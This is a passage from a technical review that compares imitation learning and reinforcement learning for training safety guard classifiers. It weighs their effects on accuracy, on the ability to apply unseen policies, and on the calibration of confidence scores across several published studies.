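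Liu and colleagues also suggest estimating in advance how much RL could add by treating the gap between the imitation model's single-sample accuracy and its pass@N (pass@k with N samples) as a loose ceiling on the gain. The ceiling is very loose when there are only two possible verdicts, because a model that gives the right verdict 5% of the time has an 81% chance of giving it at least once in 32 samples. A small gap is therefore a good reason to skip RL, but a large gap is a poor predictor of how much RL would help.

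#### Sensitivity to the RL settings

The number of rollouts per item had a larger effect on Task 1 than the choice between imitation and RL. The table gives the scores, which are probably R@P90:

| Task | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Batch size mattered just as much. Raising the effective batch size from 128 to 1,024 lifted R@P90 on Task 1 from 0.18 to 0.81, with gains levelling off at 0.85 from a batch size of 2,048. With 16 rollouts and a small batch, RL would have looked nearly useless on Task 1. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.55 between 64 and 128 rollouts, which suggests that a single score on this task can be off by several points.

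In the team's data-filtering experiment, 61 examples with mixed verdicts did as well as the full 677, but some of the reported results seem inconsistent. The subsets are listed as 76 hard examples (all sampled verdicts wrong), 61 mixed and 566 easy (all right), which add up to 703 rather than 677. If there were 540 easy examples, both the total and the 601 reported for the mixed and easy examples together would be correct. Liu and colleagues write that removing hard examples consistently helped, but F1 was 0.86 without them and 0.87 with them. The same base model also scored at most 0.61 on Task 1 in another experiment, so the test sets or settings probably differed.

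The easy examples alone were of little use, giving an F1 of 0.79, as expected from the arithmetic of GRPO. The filter also takes little expert time, because a developer can find the mixed examples by sampling verdicts on unlabelled content and then ask experts to label only those.

### Guards distilled from a strong teacher

*Safety Through Reasoning*, the Nvidia study, first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. It then sampled four outputs for each training item. All four were correct on 85% of items, and the study treated items with two or three correct outputs as difficult.

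Adding extra copies of the difficult items to the original training set and continuing imitation raised average F1 by about half a point. A second approach ran GRPO on the difficult items, starting from the model that had imitated 5,000 traces. The best of these runs gained one point on responses from JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak attempts, but lost one to two points on every other test, for an average loss of 1.1 points.

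Neither result is conclusive. The scores of models trained on different random subsets of 5,000 examples had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 0.7. The gain from further imitation is smaller than this standard error, and the loss from GRPO is about one and a half times as large as it. The two runs also used different data, since the imitation run repeated the whole original training set while the GRPO run used only difficult items.

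Two other features of the GRPO runs may have lowered RL's scores. The RL models tended to miss more harmful content, so part of the lost F1 may come from leniency that a different threshold would have corrected. The runs also used 4 to 16 rollouts per item. At Meta, 8 and 16 rollouts were far too few for Task 1 but nearly enough for Task 2.

GuardReasoner, from a different team, had a much larger imitation stage, with about 127,000 GPT-4o traces. Liu and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on hard items. The table shows F1 averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

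| Model size | Imitation | DPO on the model's own outputs | DPO with other models' outputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| 3B | 81.9 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| 8B | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.0 |

The full version gained 0.7 to 1.0 points at every size. Judging from the test set sizes, the standard error of each difference is roughly half a point, so no single gain is convincing. Gains at all three sizes are slightly stronger evidence, but weaker than three independent tests would provide, because all the models share the same test items. The 1B model's average rose even though its F1 on harmful prompts fell from 78.6 to 77.2, while its F1 on refusals rose from 86.0 to 89.0.

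The team kept the imitation loss in the DPO training objective, with a weight of 2, to stop the model from collapsing, so some of the gain may come from further imitation of correct outputs. Adding outputs from three other models, each trained on a different part of the data, gave a larger gain than the model's own outputs did at every model size. This suggests that finding more hard items mattered at least as much as training the model on its own mistakes, though the extra outputs also added training pairs.

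GuardReasoner-Omni, which also handles images, video and audio, used GRPO after imitating about 181,000 traces. Zhu and colleagues report these F1 scores:

| Model | Prompts, 3B | Responses, 3B | Prompts, 7B | Responses, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.3 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 71.8 |
| GRPO, reward for accuracy | 86.2 | 71.4 | 86.1 | 73.1 |
| GRPO, with a penalty for long correct outputs | 86.2 | 72.8 | 86.4 | 72.9 |

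The final models gained 0.9 to 1.3 points. The averages cover 32 benchmarks, some with as many as 14,000 items, so sampling of test items should matter less than in the smaller studies, but training variation could still matter. The two GRPO versions of the 3B model differ by 1.3 points on responses, as much as the final version's gain over imitation. Shorter reasoning may have helped the 3B model, but it did not help the 7B model on the same task. The effect on length is much clearer. The length penalty cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 with no consistent loss of accuracy.

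These modest gains make sense given how few items still produced mixed verdicts. In the Nvidia study, at most 15% of items did. GuardReasoner's DPO stage used 14,000 to 23,000 pairs from about 127,000 items, or 11% to 18%, even with help from other models. If 15% of items are mixed and the model is right on 60% of its samples for them, making it right every time would add six points. The realistic gain is much smaller because some of those items have disputed or wrong labels. DPO on mixed items gave DT-Guard a gain of similar size.

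### Two million examples and both output orders

*YuFeng-XGuard*, from Alibaba, has by far the largest imitation stage, with 2 million examples in the experiment on RL. Its developers ran GRPO on the same dataset, so new labels cannot explain any improvement. The reward gave half a point for the right verdict and half for the right category, and subtracted 0.2 for a wrong format. They then tested each model in both output orders. The safe-completion tests check whether a guard passes constructive, harmless answers. All scores are F1.

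| Test group | Label first: imitation | Label first: with RL | Reason first: imitation | Reason first: with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.5 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| Responses | 80.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.5 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| Attack prompts | 93.7 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 |
| Attack responses | 83.8 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
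| Safe-completion prompts | 89.3 | 89.9 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Safe-completion responses | 53.9 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 54.8 |

With RL, reason-first scores rose in all eight groups, by an average of 2.2 points. If RL had no effect and the groups were independent, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be 0.8%. Label-first scores rose in six groups and fell in two, for an average gain of 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Both columns with RL come from one trained model, so the calculation does not account for variation between training runs.

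Much of the reason-first gain from RL made up for the imitation model's weakness at reasoning before it answered. After imitation, reasoning first scored lower than answering first in every group, by 1.4 points on average, but after RL it scored 0.5 points higher. The developers describe an imitation stage that teaches the model to classify and then explain, so RL may have been its first real practice at explaining before it classified. Imitation on the same examples, with the explanation placed before the classification, might have closed much of the gap. Multilingual prompts are the main exception, because the reason-first score after RL was three points above the better of the two imitation scores.

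The released model was trained only by imitation. The developers wanted it to give its verdict in the first token, and RL did little to improve that mode. More imitation data may also have helped more than RL. The released 8B model, trained on the full dataset, scored 83.9 on multilingual prompts, compared with 76.5 for the label-first RL model trained on 2 million examples, although other settings may also have differed between the two results.

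### The pattern and its possible causes

The number of imitation examples does not predict the gain from RL very well. RL gave the Nvidia model no measurable benefit after 5,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, but RL still improved reason-first verdicts after 2 million label-first examples. A better predictor is how thoroughly imitation had trained the model in the output order being tested. The gains were large after GSPR's short cold start and after moderate imitation at Meta, and visible when YuFeng-XGuard had to reason first. In guards that had already imitated many reasoning traces, the gains were about one point at most, and sometimes negative.

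| Study | Imitation before the second stage | Change after it | New labels in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (GSPR) | 1,383 traces | +3.7 to +3.8 accuracy, in domain | About 48,000 |
| Liu and colleagues (Meta) | Thousands of examples | +5 to +15 R@P90 | A few hundred, from experts |
| *Safety Through Reasoning* | 5,000 traces | −1.1 F1 | Probably most of the difficult items |
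| Liu and colleagues (GuardReasoner, DPO) | 127,000 traces | +0.7 to +1.0 F1 | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | 181,000 traces | +0.9 to +1.3 F1 | None |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, reason first | 2 million examples | +1.5 to +5.2 F1 | None |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, label first | 2 million examples | −0.3 to +1.2 F1 | None |

The most obvious alternative explanation for the gains is new labels rather than RL itself. The two studies with the largest gains are also the ones where RL used labels that the imitation stage lacked. In the studies where the second stage reused the imitation data, the gains were mostly around one or two points. The studies also use different metrics, which exaggerates the contrast, because a small improvement near a strict threshold can raise recall at 90% precision (R@P90) a lot while barely changing accuracy.

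The base model may also matter. GSPR, the Meta study and *YuFeng-XGuard* all used Qwen models, and the only clear loss came from GRPO on a Llama model. That was a single study with a strong teacher and few rollouts, so the model family, the teacher or the RL settings could have caused the loss.

The same pattern could appear without any special interaction between imitation and RL if the models had little room left to improve. The final GSPR models agree with about 82% to 83% of the labels in BeaverTails, and the dataset's human annotators agreed with one another 82% of the time. Near that level, a second training stage is unlikely to produce a large gain, and part of any gain may come from matching the annotators' labelling habits more closely.

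These studies lack controls that would settle much of the question of what RL adds beyond imitation. The closest are GSPR's imitation run on the full data and Nvidia's further imitation training on difficult items, but GSPR's run probably left out reasoning, and Nvidia's used a different mix of data from the RL run. None of the studies reports rejection sampling on the same items.

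## Applying policies the classifier was not trained on

A guard model trained on one fixed policy can score well without using the rules in its prompt. But operators revise their rules, and different products need different ones, so a guard may have to apply a policy it was not trained on. Developers often give this as a reason to use RL, but the evidence so far suggests that varying the policy in the training data contributes more.

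### How to tell whether a guard reads the policy

*YuFeng-XGuard* gives the example of a user who asks for three selling points for a mousetrap, stressing that it can catch weasels. An ordinary safety policy permits this request, but the policy of an online shop that bans hunting tools does not. A classifier trained only on one policy's labels gives the same verdict under both policies.

A test can pair the same content with two policies that require opposite verdicts. A guard that ignores the policy gets one verdict in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50%, but it never gets both right. Random guessing also gives 50% accuracy, but it gets both verdicts right in a quarter of the pairs. If a guard gets both right in well under 25% of pairs, it mostly repeats its verdict when the policy changes.

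Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a test for images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. It has 2,000 items but only 265 images, and almost every image is allowed under some policies and blocked under others. A medical policy might allow nudity in a teaching context, while a family policy blocks it everywhere. To determine the correct verdicts, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and a program applied each policy's rules to those facts. People who took the test were right on 88% to 90% of items.

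The main metric, the Policy Shift Score, is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right, averaged over groups with the same image and type of risk. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an image guard whose training included RL, had an F1 of 59.2% but a Policy Shift Score of 3.2%. It flagged a good deal of risky content but rarely changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed.

RL alone does not prevent a model from learning to ignore the policy. If every training prompt contains the same policy, a model that ignores it can earn the full reward, just as it can reach the lowest loss under imitation. Any advantage for RL is likely to be indirect. The general model that training starts from can already follow written instructions to some extent, and RL may preserve more of that ability than imitation does. *RL's Razor* found that RL caused less forgetting on other tasks.

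### Imitation and RL on the same image data

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares an imitation model and an RL model trained on the same data. The imitation model, QwenGuard, is an existing guard that its developers trained on their LlavaGuard dataset. Piao and colleagues trained the RL model, SafeGuard-VL-RL, by applying GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on that dataset, with no imitation stage. General ability is the average score on four visual question-answering tests.

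| Test | Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | QwenGuard-7B (imitation) | SafeGuard-VL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's own test | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| SafeEditBench | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| General ability | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

The imitation-trained classifier scores 13 points higher than the RL-trained one on its own test set, but the RL-trained classifier scores 19 points higher on UnsafeBench, which has its own harm categories. UnsafeBench has about 2,000 test images, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. QwenGuard's F1 there ranged from 74.2% on shocking images to 3.7% on spam, which suggests that it had learned to recognize some kinds of harm but not others.

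QwenGuard's general ability scores dropped partly because it often didn't answer in the expected format. Half of the drop comes from BLINK, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, where its score fell from 54.7% to 12.1%. Guessing would score higher, so QwenGuard must often have given no usable answer. In one published example, it is asked how many cars are oncoming and gives a safety assessment instead. A guard doesn't need to count cars, but one that no longer follows its prompt will probably struggle with a new policy too.

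The comparison isn't fully matched, because two teams chose the training settings and output formats. Another result from the same study suggests that imitation itself was not the problem. Piao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on captions for about 100,000 unsafe images. A second model had edited the captions to restore the unsafe details that the base model tends to leave out. The captions contained no safety verdicts, yet the model trained on them scored 67.0% on UnsafeBench, more than with RL alone. Adding RL afterwards raised the score to 72.2%. This comparison with RL isn't matched either, because the caption training added many new images, but it shows that imitation can improve performance on unfamiliar categories when the targets are not one policy's labels.

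#### Training on a single policy

Piao and colleagues also trained models on one policy at a time and tested them on five. The policies range from L1, which permits every test image, to L5, which bans even a kiss. The scores are F1, except under L1, where they are accuracy because there are no violations.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
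| Imitation on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Imitation on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| RL on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Imitation on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| RL on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Imitation on L1 produced a model that calls everything safe, which is useless under any other policy. RL on the same data avoided this collapse, but the model barely learned L1. Its accuracy there rose only from 47.5% to 50.0%, although answering "safe" every time would have earned the full reward. A longer or more aggressive RL run could well have collapsed the same way, because both objectives have the same best solution on this data.

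The other rows show no general advantage for RL. After training on L4, the average score on the four unseen policies was 44.2 for imitation and 43.7 for RL, compared with 43.9 for the untrained model. After training on L5, the averages were 43.5 for imitation and 42.6 for RL. Neither method improved performance on unseen policies, but imitation learned L5 much better than RL did.

#### The limits of the image tests

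SafeEditBench, the source of these five-policy scores, has only 62 pairs of images, each an unsafe image and an edited version without the harmful detail. With 124 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 4.5 points. The RL model's overall score of 45.6 is lower than the untrained model's 48.7, but the difference could easily be chance. The published overall scores also don't match the plain averages of the five policy scores, which are 46.9 for the RL model and 49.3 for the untrained one. On either calculation, there is no sign that RL improved the model's ability to apply these policies.

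Song and colleagues' larger test gives a similar result. SafeGuard-VL-RL had a Policy Shift Score of 4.0%, compared with 4.8% for the untrained model and 9.6% for QwenGuard. RL raised F1 from 20.6% to 51.0%, but accuracy only from 52.6% to 53.4%, so the model mainly flagged more images. SafeGuard-VL-RL answered in about 154 milliseconds, as fast as a model that outputs five tokens, so it probably wrote no reasoning in this test and might have done better if it had.

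### Unfamiliar categories and attacks in RSafe

Zheng and colleagues trained RSafe by RL on about 10,000 text items, with a list of 18 harm categories in the prompt. They kept WildGuardTest out of the training data and used it to test for new categories and attacks. In the adaptive version, they replaced RSafe's usual list with WildGuardTest's own categories. These are the F1 scores on harmful prompts:

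| Model | All prompts | Direct prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 8B | 77.2 | 87.2 | 60.9 |
| RSafe, usual categories | 77.2 | 84.5 | 66.8 |
| RSafe, WildGuardTest's categories | 82.3 | 89.9 | 71.7 |

With its usual categories, RSafe was better than Llama Guard on disguised attacks, worse on direct requests and equal overall. The new list improved both scores, which is good evidence that RSafe uses the categories in its prompt.

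It isn't evidence that RL taught RSafe to do so. The study has no imitation baseline on the same data, and Zheng and colleagues didn't report how the untrained model performed with the new list, which might have helped that model just as much. Llama Guard also takes its categories from the prompt, but only RSafe got the list that matched the test.

The categories are also less new than described. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for Superman's home address, which WildGuardTest labels as a harmful request for private information. Zheng and colleagues say RSafe's usual list lacks this category, but the list includes "Privacy & PII" (personally identifiable information). Some of the adaptive version's gain may therefore come from wording that more closely matches how the test is labelled.

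In an ablation on the six standard test sets, RL raised RSafe's average F1 from 69.6% to 81.8%. F1 rose from 71.7% to 83.2% on BeaverTails, which contributed training data, but only from 75.8% to 76.4% on OpenAI Moderation, which did not. Gains weren't consistently larger on datasets used in training, though. F1 on responses to XSTest prompts more than doubled without any XSTest training data. GSPR's gains on unfamiliar datasets were similarly uneven.

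### Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI designed its internal Safety Reasoner from the start to read policies. The model's training began with RL that rewarded agreement with expert judgments, and in each task the model labeled content under a written policy. OpenAI can now update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open implementation of the same approach, but gives few details of how it trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models.

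OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the model receives several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
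| gpt-oss-120b, before safeguard training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before safeguard training | 32.1% |

These scores look low because errors accumulate across policies. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, and 32.5% to about 80%.

With the extra training, the smaller safeguard model gained 11.5 points over its base and the larger one gained 13.8. But OpenAI has no imitation-trained version for comparison, so the gains could come from RL, the expert labels or practice with many policies. It is also unclear how much the test policies differ from those used in training. On two public datasets, the gains over the base models were only 2.5 to 4.2 points of F1.

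OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This makes sense when the policy is stable, because the labels reflect many small decisions that the written rules leave out. An operator who already has that many labels may not need a model that can apply any policy.

### Guards that learned to follow new policies by imitation

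The released version of YuFeng-XGuard had no RL stage, but its developers trained it on changing policies. They gave a teacher model existing safety examples and had it write new rules that either kept or reversed the original verdict. Some rules added a category, while others widened or narrowed an existing one. For example, if a text was harmless, the teacher might write a rule banning that kind of text. The teacher then judged each text again using only the new rules, and a second model discarded examples whose verdict did not follow from those rules.

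The team tested the result on two benchmarks of its own. One adds rules for an online shop, and the other changes the scope of existing categories. The scores are F1:

| Model | Shop rules | Changed scope |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.95 | 0.77 |

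YuFeng-XGuard beat gpt-oss-safeguard on both, so a guard can learn to apply new rules without RL. The general Qwen3-8B model, with no guard training, did about as well when it reasoned first. Imitation made it possible to reach a similar score with an immediate verdict.

The second benchmark is hard to interpret. If half of its items are violations, a guard that flags everything would score 0.67. gpt-oss-safeguard also scores 0.67, and its recall of 95% and precision of 52% suggest that it flagged almost everything.

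*AdaGuard: An Adaptive Guard Model with User-defined Policies* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different AdaGuard from Capital One's, reports less favourable results for YuFeng-XGuard. On DynaBench, the set of user-written rules from *DynaGuard*, where half the items are violations, YuFeng-XGuard's accuracy was 50.1%, no better than chance. Feng and colleagues had to express the whole policy as a single YuFeng-XGuard category, and 36 of the 543 outputs were invalid. That explains some of the failure, but a guard that can apply any policy should handle an unfamiliar layout better.

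#### Shieldstral

Shieldstral, from July 2026, also learned only by imitation. Its developers relabelled public data by pairing the same content with different yes-or-no questions. For example, a violent text appears with a question about violence, where the answer is "yes", and with a question about another harm, where the answer is "no", so the model can't get both right just by recognising that the text is harmful. The developers also had a language model write 4.4 million examples that contrast closely related categories.

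The ablation in *Shieldstral* measures what those extra examples added on categories that the developers had designed separately from the training ones:

| Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 62.7 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Public data and generated contrasts | 77.6 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |

The 23-point gain in F1 exaggerates the improvement. About 62% of the items are violations, so answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 77%, well above the first model's score. Much of the gain came from answering "yes" more often. But accuracy also rose by 15 points, so the model got better at telling the categories apart. The validation set may have been easier because the same language models wrote both it and the training examples.

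On a separate test written by other language models, the final Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large and reasons before answering. This test keeps the question the same and changes the content, for example from an assault to a kidnapping. The result shows that Shieldstral can separate related harms, but the test doesn't check whether its verdict on the same text changes when the policy does.

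Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) have a similar aim in *CoPE*. They designed their method, Contradictory Example Training, to make the model interpret policies instead of memorising them. Their 9-billion-parameter guard model matched or beat much larger frontier models across seven areas of harm.

### Varied policies or a different training method

Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard offers the clearest view of how much each stage contributes when the policies vary. Their training set has 10,939 examples, most of them records of what an AI agent did, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples keep the record and change the rules, while others keep the rules and change what the agent did. The team first trained the guard by imitation and then by a variant of GRPO that gives full reward only for the exact list of broken rules. These are the accuracies of the 8-billion-parameter model,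 in percent:

| Stage | Own test, 1,000 items | DynaBench, 543 items |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guard, Qwen3Guard | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| After imitation | 88.4 | 74.8 |
| After imitation and RL | 89.5 | 76.8 |

Imitation on varied policies raised accuracy by 29.5 points on the team's own test and by 22.9 on DynaBench, whose rules come from other developers. RL then added 1.1 and 2.0 points. The DynaBench gain from RL is 11 more correct answers out of 543, little more than the standard error of a single score. RL may have helped more with identifying which rules were broken, since the share of DynaBench answers that listed them exactly rose from 67.4% to 70.7%. But in the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the team's own test fell from 89.9% to 89.3% after RL.

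The contrast looks larger than it is for two reasons. Qwen3Guard has a fixed set of categories, so it also had to learn a new task and output format during imitation, and Feng and colleagues scored the imitation checkpoint with an older version of their evaluation code. They present the change after RL as a descriptive comparison of two saved models rather than a controlled estimate.

Song and colleagues' guard, PolicyShiftGuard, starts from the same model as SafeGuard-VL-RL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but was trained by supervised learning on varied policies. It scored 64.1% on UnsafeBench, close to the RL model's 62.4%. Its lead was larger on SafeEditBench, at 61.7% compared with 45.6%, and on the Policy Shift Score, at 72.1% compared with 4.0%. The last gap is partly due to the same procedure producing both PolicyShiftGuard's training data and the test. SafeEditBench comes from another team, though,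 and the 16-point gap there is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the test is small.

#### What kind of variation helps

The first stage of PolicyShiftGuard's training was ordinary imitation on 3,000 examples, each with seven policies in random order and with random labels. This was enough to raise the Policy Shift Score from 9.5% to 83.1% on familiar policies and from 0% to 57.5% on held-out ones. Shuffling alone doesn't explain the result, because the score on held-out policies was about 67% without it, although average F1 was lower.

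The second stage used pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. Besides imitating the correct answers, the model had to give "unsafe" a higher score under the blocking policy than under the allowing one, by a set margin. If s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the margin, the added loss is

max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

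This raised the score on held-out policies to 70.4% but lowered it somewhat on familiar ones. When Song and colleagues removed the added loss but kept the paired examples, average F1 fell to 59.2%, below the 72.9% the model reached after the first stage. So the training objective matters as well as the data. The added loss compares the same answer under two policies, which GRPO does not do because it compares different answers to one prompt.

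Song and colleagues also applied RL to a version of the classifier that reasons before giving a verdict. Average F1 rose from 64.0% to 64.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 61.5% to 61.1% in the smaller one. The test was a diagnostic, so a better-tuned RL stage might do more. Reasoning itself lowered scores in this study, whereas Nvidia's text guards improved on custom policies by imitating a teacher model's reasoning.

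Training on varied policies and using RL don't guarantee that a guard will apply the rules it is given. The DynaGuard team trained its model by imitation on 40,000 examples with user-written rules and 40,000 ordinary safety examples, then applied GRPO to 11,000 examples from the same mixture. *LPG* (2026), which presents another guard for custom policies, reports a test that deleted only the rule each item had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict on 36% of these items, while the general Qwen3-4B model did so on 82% when it reasoned first. The two had nearly the same F1 with the full policy. DynaGuard may have learned to flag content that looks like a typical violation, even when the policy no longer contains the rule against it.

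Separating the two explanations would take four training runs from one base model, two with imitation and two with RL, where each method trains once on a fixed policy and once on varied policies. All four runs should use the same content and number of labels, and the test should pair each item with policies from another source. Piao and colleagues come close to the two fixed-policy runs, and Feng and colleagues cover imitation on varied policies, with RL added afterwards. None of these studies includes all four runs. If RL teaches a guard to apply new policies, its lead over imitation should remain when both train on varied policies.

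## Confidence scores, thresholds and the cost of reasoning

Most of the gains from RL described so far are in accuracy or F1, which depend only on the model's verdicts. An operator usually needs a confidence score as well. The classifier may block content automatically above one threshold and send it to human reviewers above a lower one, and the operator may move both thresholds when complaints rise or reviewers are short. RL with a 0/1 reward does not reward the model for indicating uncertainty, and a reasoning trace can make its scores harder to use.

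### Ranking and calibration

A usable score ranks unsafe items above safe ones. Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on this ranking, so rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect recall.

Some uses also require calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of items scored 0.8, for example, are unsafe. When a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the rule of flagging everything above 0.2 works only if about 20% of items scored 0.2 are unsafe. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A classifier can have an ECE of zero even if its scores don't rank items at all. This happens if 30% of items are unsafe and it gives every item a score of 0.3, so no threshold can separate unsafe items from safe ones.

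Hu tests confidence scores by sending the least confident verdicts to human reviewers and comparing the results with those from sending items at random. Lek and colleagues count the verdicts that are wrong despite a confidence above 90%, since these errors would never reach a reviewer. They found that WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard were among the most accurate classifiers they tested but had less reliable confidence scores.

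### Why a 0/1 reward favours certainty

Suppose 70% of reviewers would call an item unsafe, and the training data contain many similar items, each labelled by one reviewer. Let s be the probability the model gives "unsafe". The expected cross-entropy, which imitation minimises, is

−0.7 log s − 0.3 log(1 − s)

Its slope is zero when 0.7/s = 0.3/(1 − s), which gives s = 0.7. The expected 0/1 reward is

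0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

The average reward keeps rising until s = 1. A model that answers "unsafe" 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, and one that always answers "unsafe" earns 0.70. The best answer is the same whether 51% or 99% of reviewers would call an item unsafe, so a fully optimised model no longer distinguishes the two cases.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Cross-entropy is proper but the 0/1 reward isn't, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects models trained on the 0/1 reward to be overconfident.

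In practice, training stops before the optimum, which may preserve some of the ranking. If a share q of reviewers would call an item unsafe, the expected gradient on its logit is (2q − 1)s(1 − s), where s is the model's probability that the item is unsafe. From the same starting point, the gradient is about two and a half times as large at q = 0.99 as at q = 0.7. The clearer item's score therefore rises faster, so for a while the scores can be too extreme but still in the right order. Rescaling them on a validation set would then restore calibration.

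Training by imitation doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence scores either, and WildGuard is an example. Cross-entropy loss encourages calibration on the training data, but a model can still be overconfident about unfamiliar content or after too many passes over that data.

### How a reasoning trace affects the score

A reason-first guard usually writes its conclusion in the reasoning, before it gives the label. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a trace that ends with the conclusion that the detection is malicious. The label that follows is then almost certain to be "malicious", even if the reasoning is unsound.

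Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study, measured what this does at strict thresholds. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training data and tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses, with and without reasoning. The figures are averages in percent:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6 | 76.9 |
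| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0 | 62.6 |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.7 | 19.8 |

Reasoning improved the verdicts but made the score much worse at strict thresholds. At the default threshold, the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe items. Lowering that rate to 1% requires a score that separates false alarms from correct flags, but most scores for both were close to 0 or 1. Chegini and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score. For one harmless ToxicChat message, an untuned Llama model's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

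This experiment tests reasoning rather than RL, because the fine-tuned model was trained entirely by imitation. At a 1% false positive rate, the untuned Llama model's recall was 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without it, so most of the gap appeared during imitation training. One likely cause is that GPT-4o already had the verdict when it wrote the training traces, so they contain few examples of unresolved doubt.

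The general reasoning models in the study show the same gap. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL, had a recall of 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without it. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 22.3% with reasoning and 39.9% without it.

### Scores after imitation and after RL

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared imitation and GRPO on content moderation in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 items from OpenAI Moderation and tested them on the rest, about 1,180 items.

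| Model | Accuracy, imitation | ECE, imitation | Accuracy, GRPO | ECE, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.7 | 3.5 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5 | 5.3 | 89.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.1 | 3.9 | 88.8 | 10.7 |

For each GRPO model, accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 100. A model that is always 100% confident would produce this pattern, because its calibration error equals its error rate. The GRPO models' confidence scores therefore barely help an operator find the models' mistakes. With a standard error of about one point, the accuracy gain over imitation is clear only for the smallest model.

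The imitation models gave a label immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so reasoning, rather than the training method, could explain much of the difference in calibration. The untrained models also had nearly total confidence in their labels, with accuracy and calibration error adding up to 98 or 99, so GRPO mostly failed to correct overconfidence that was already there.

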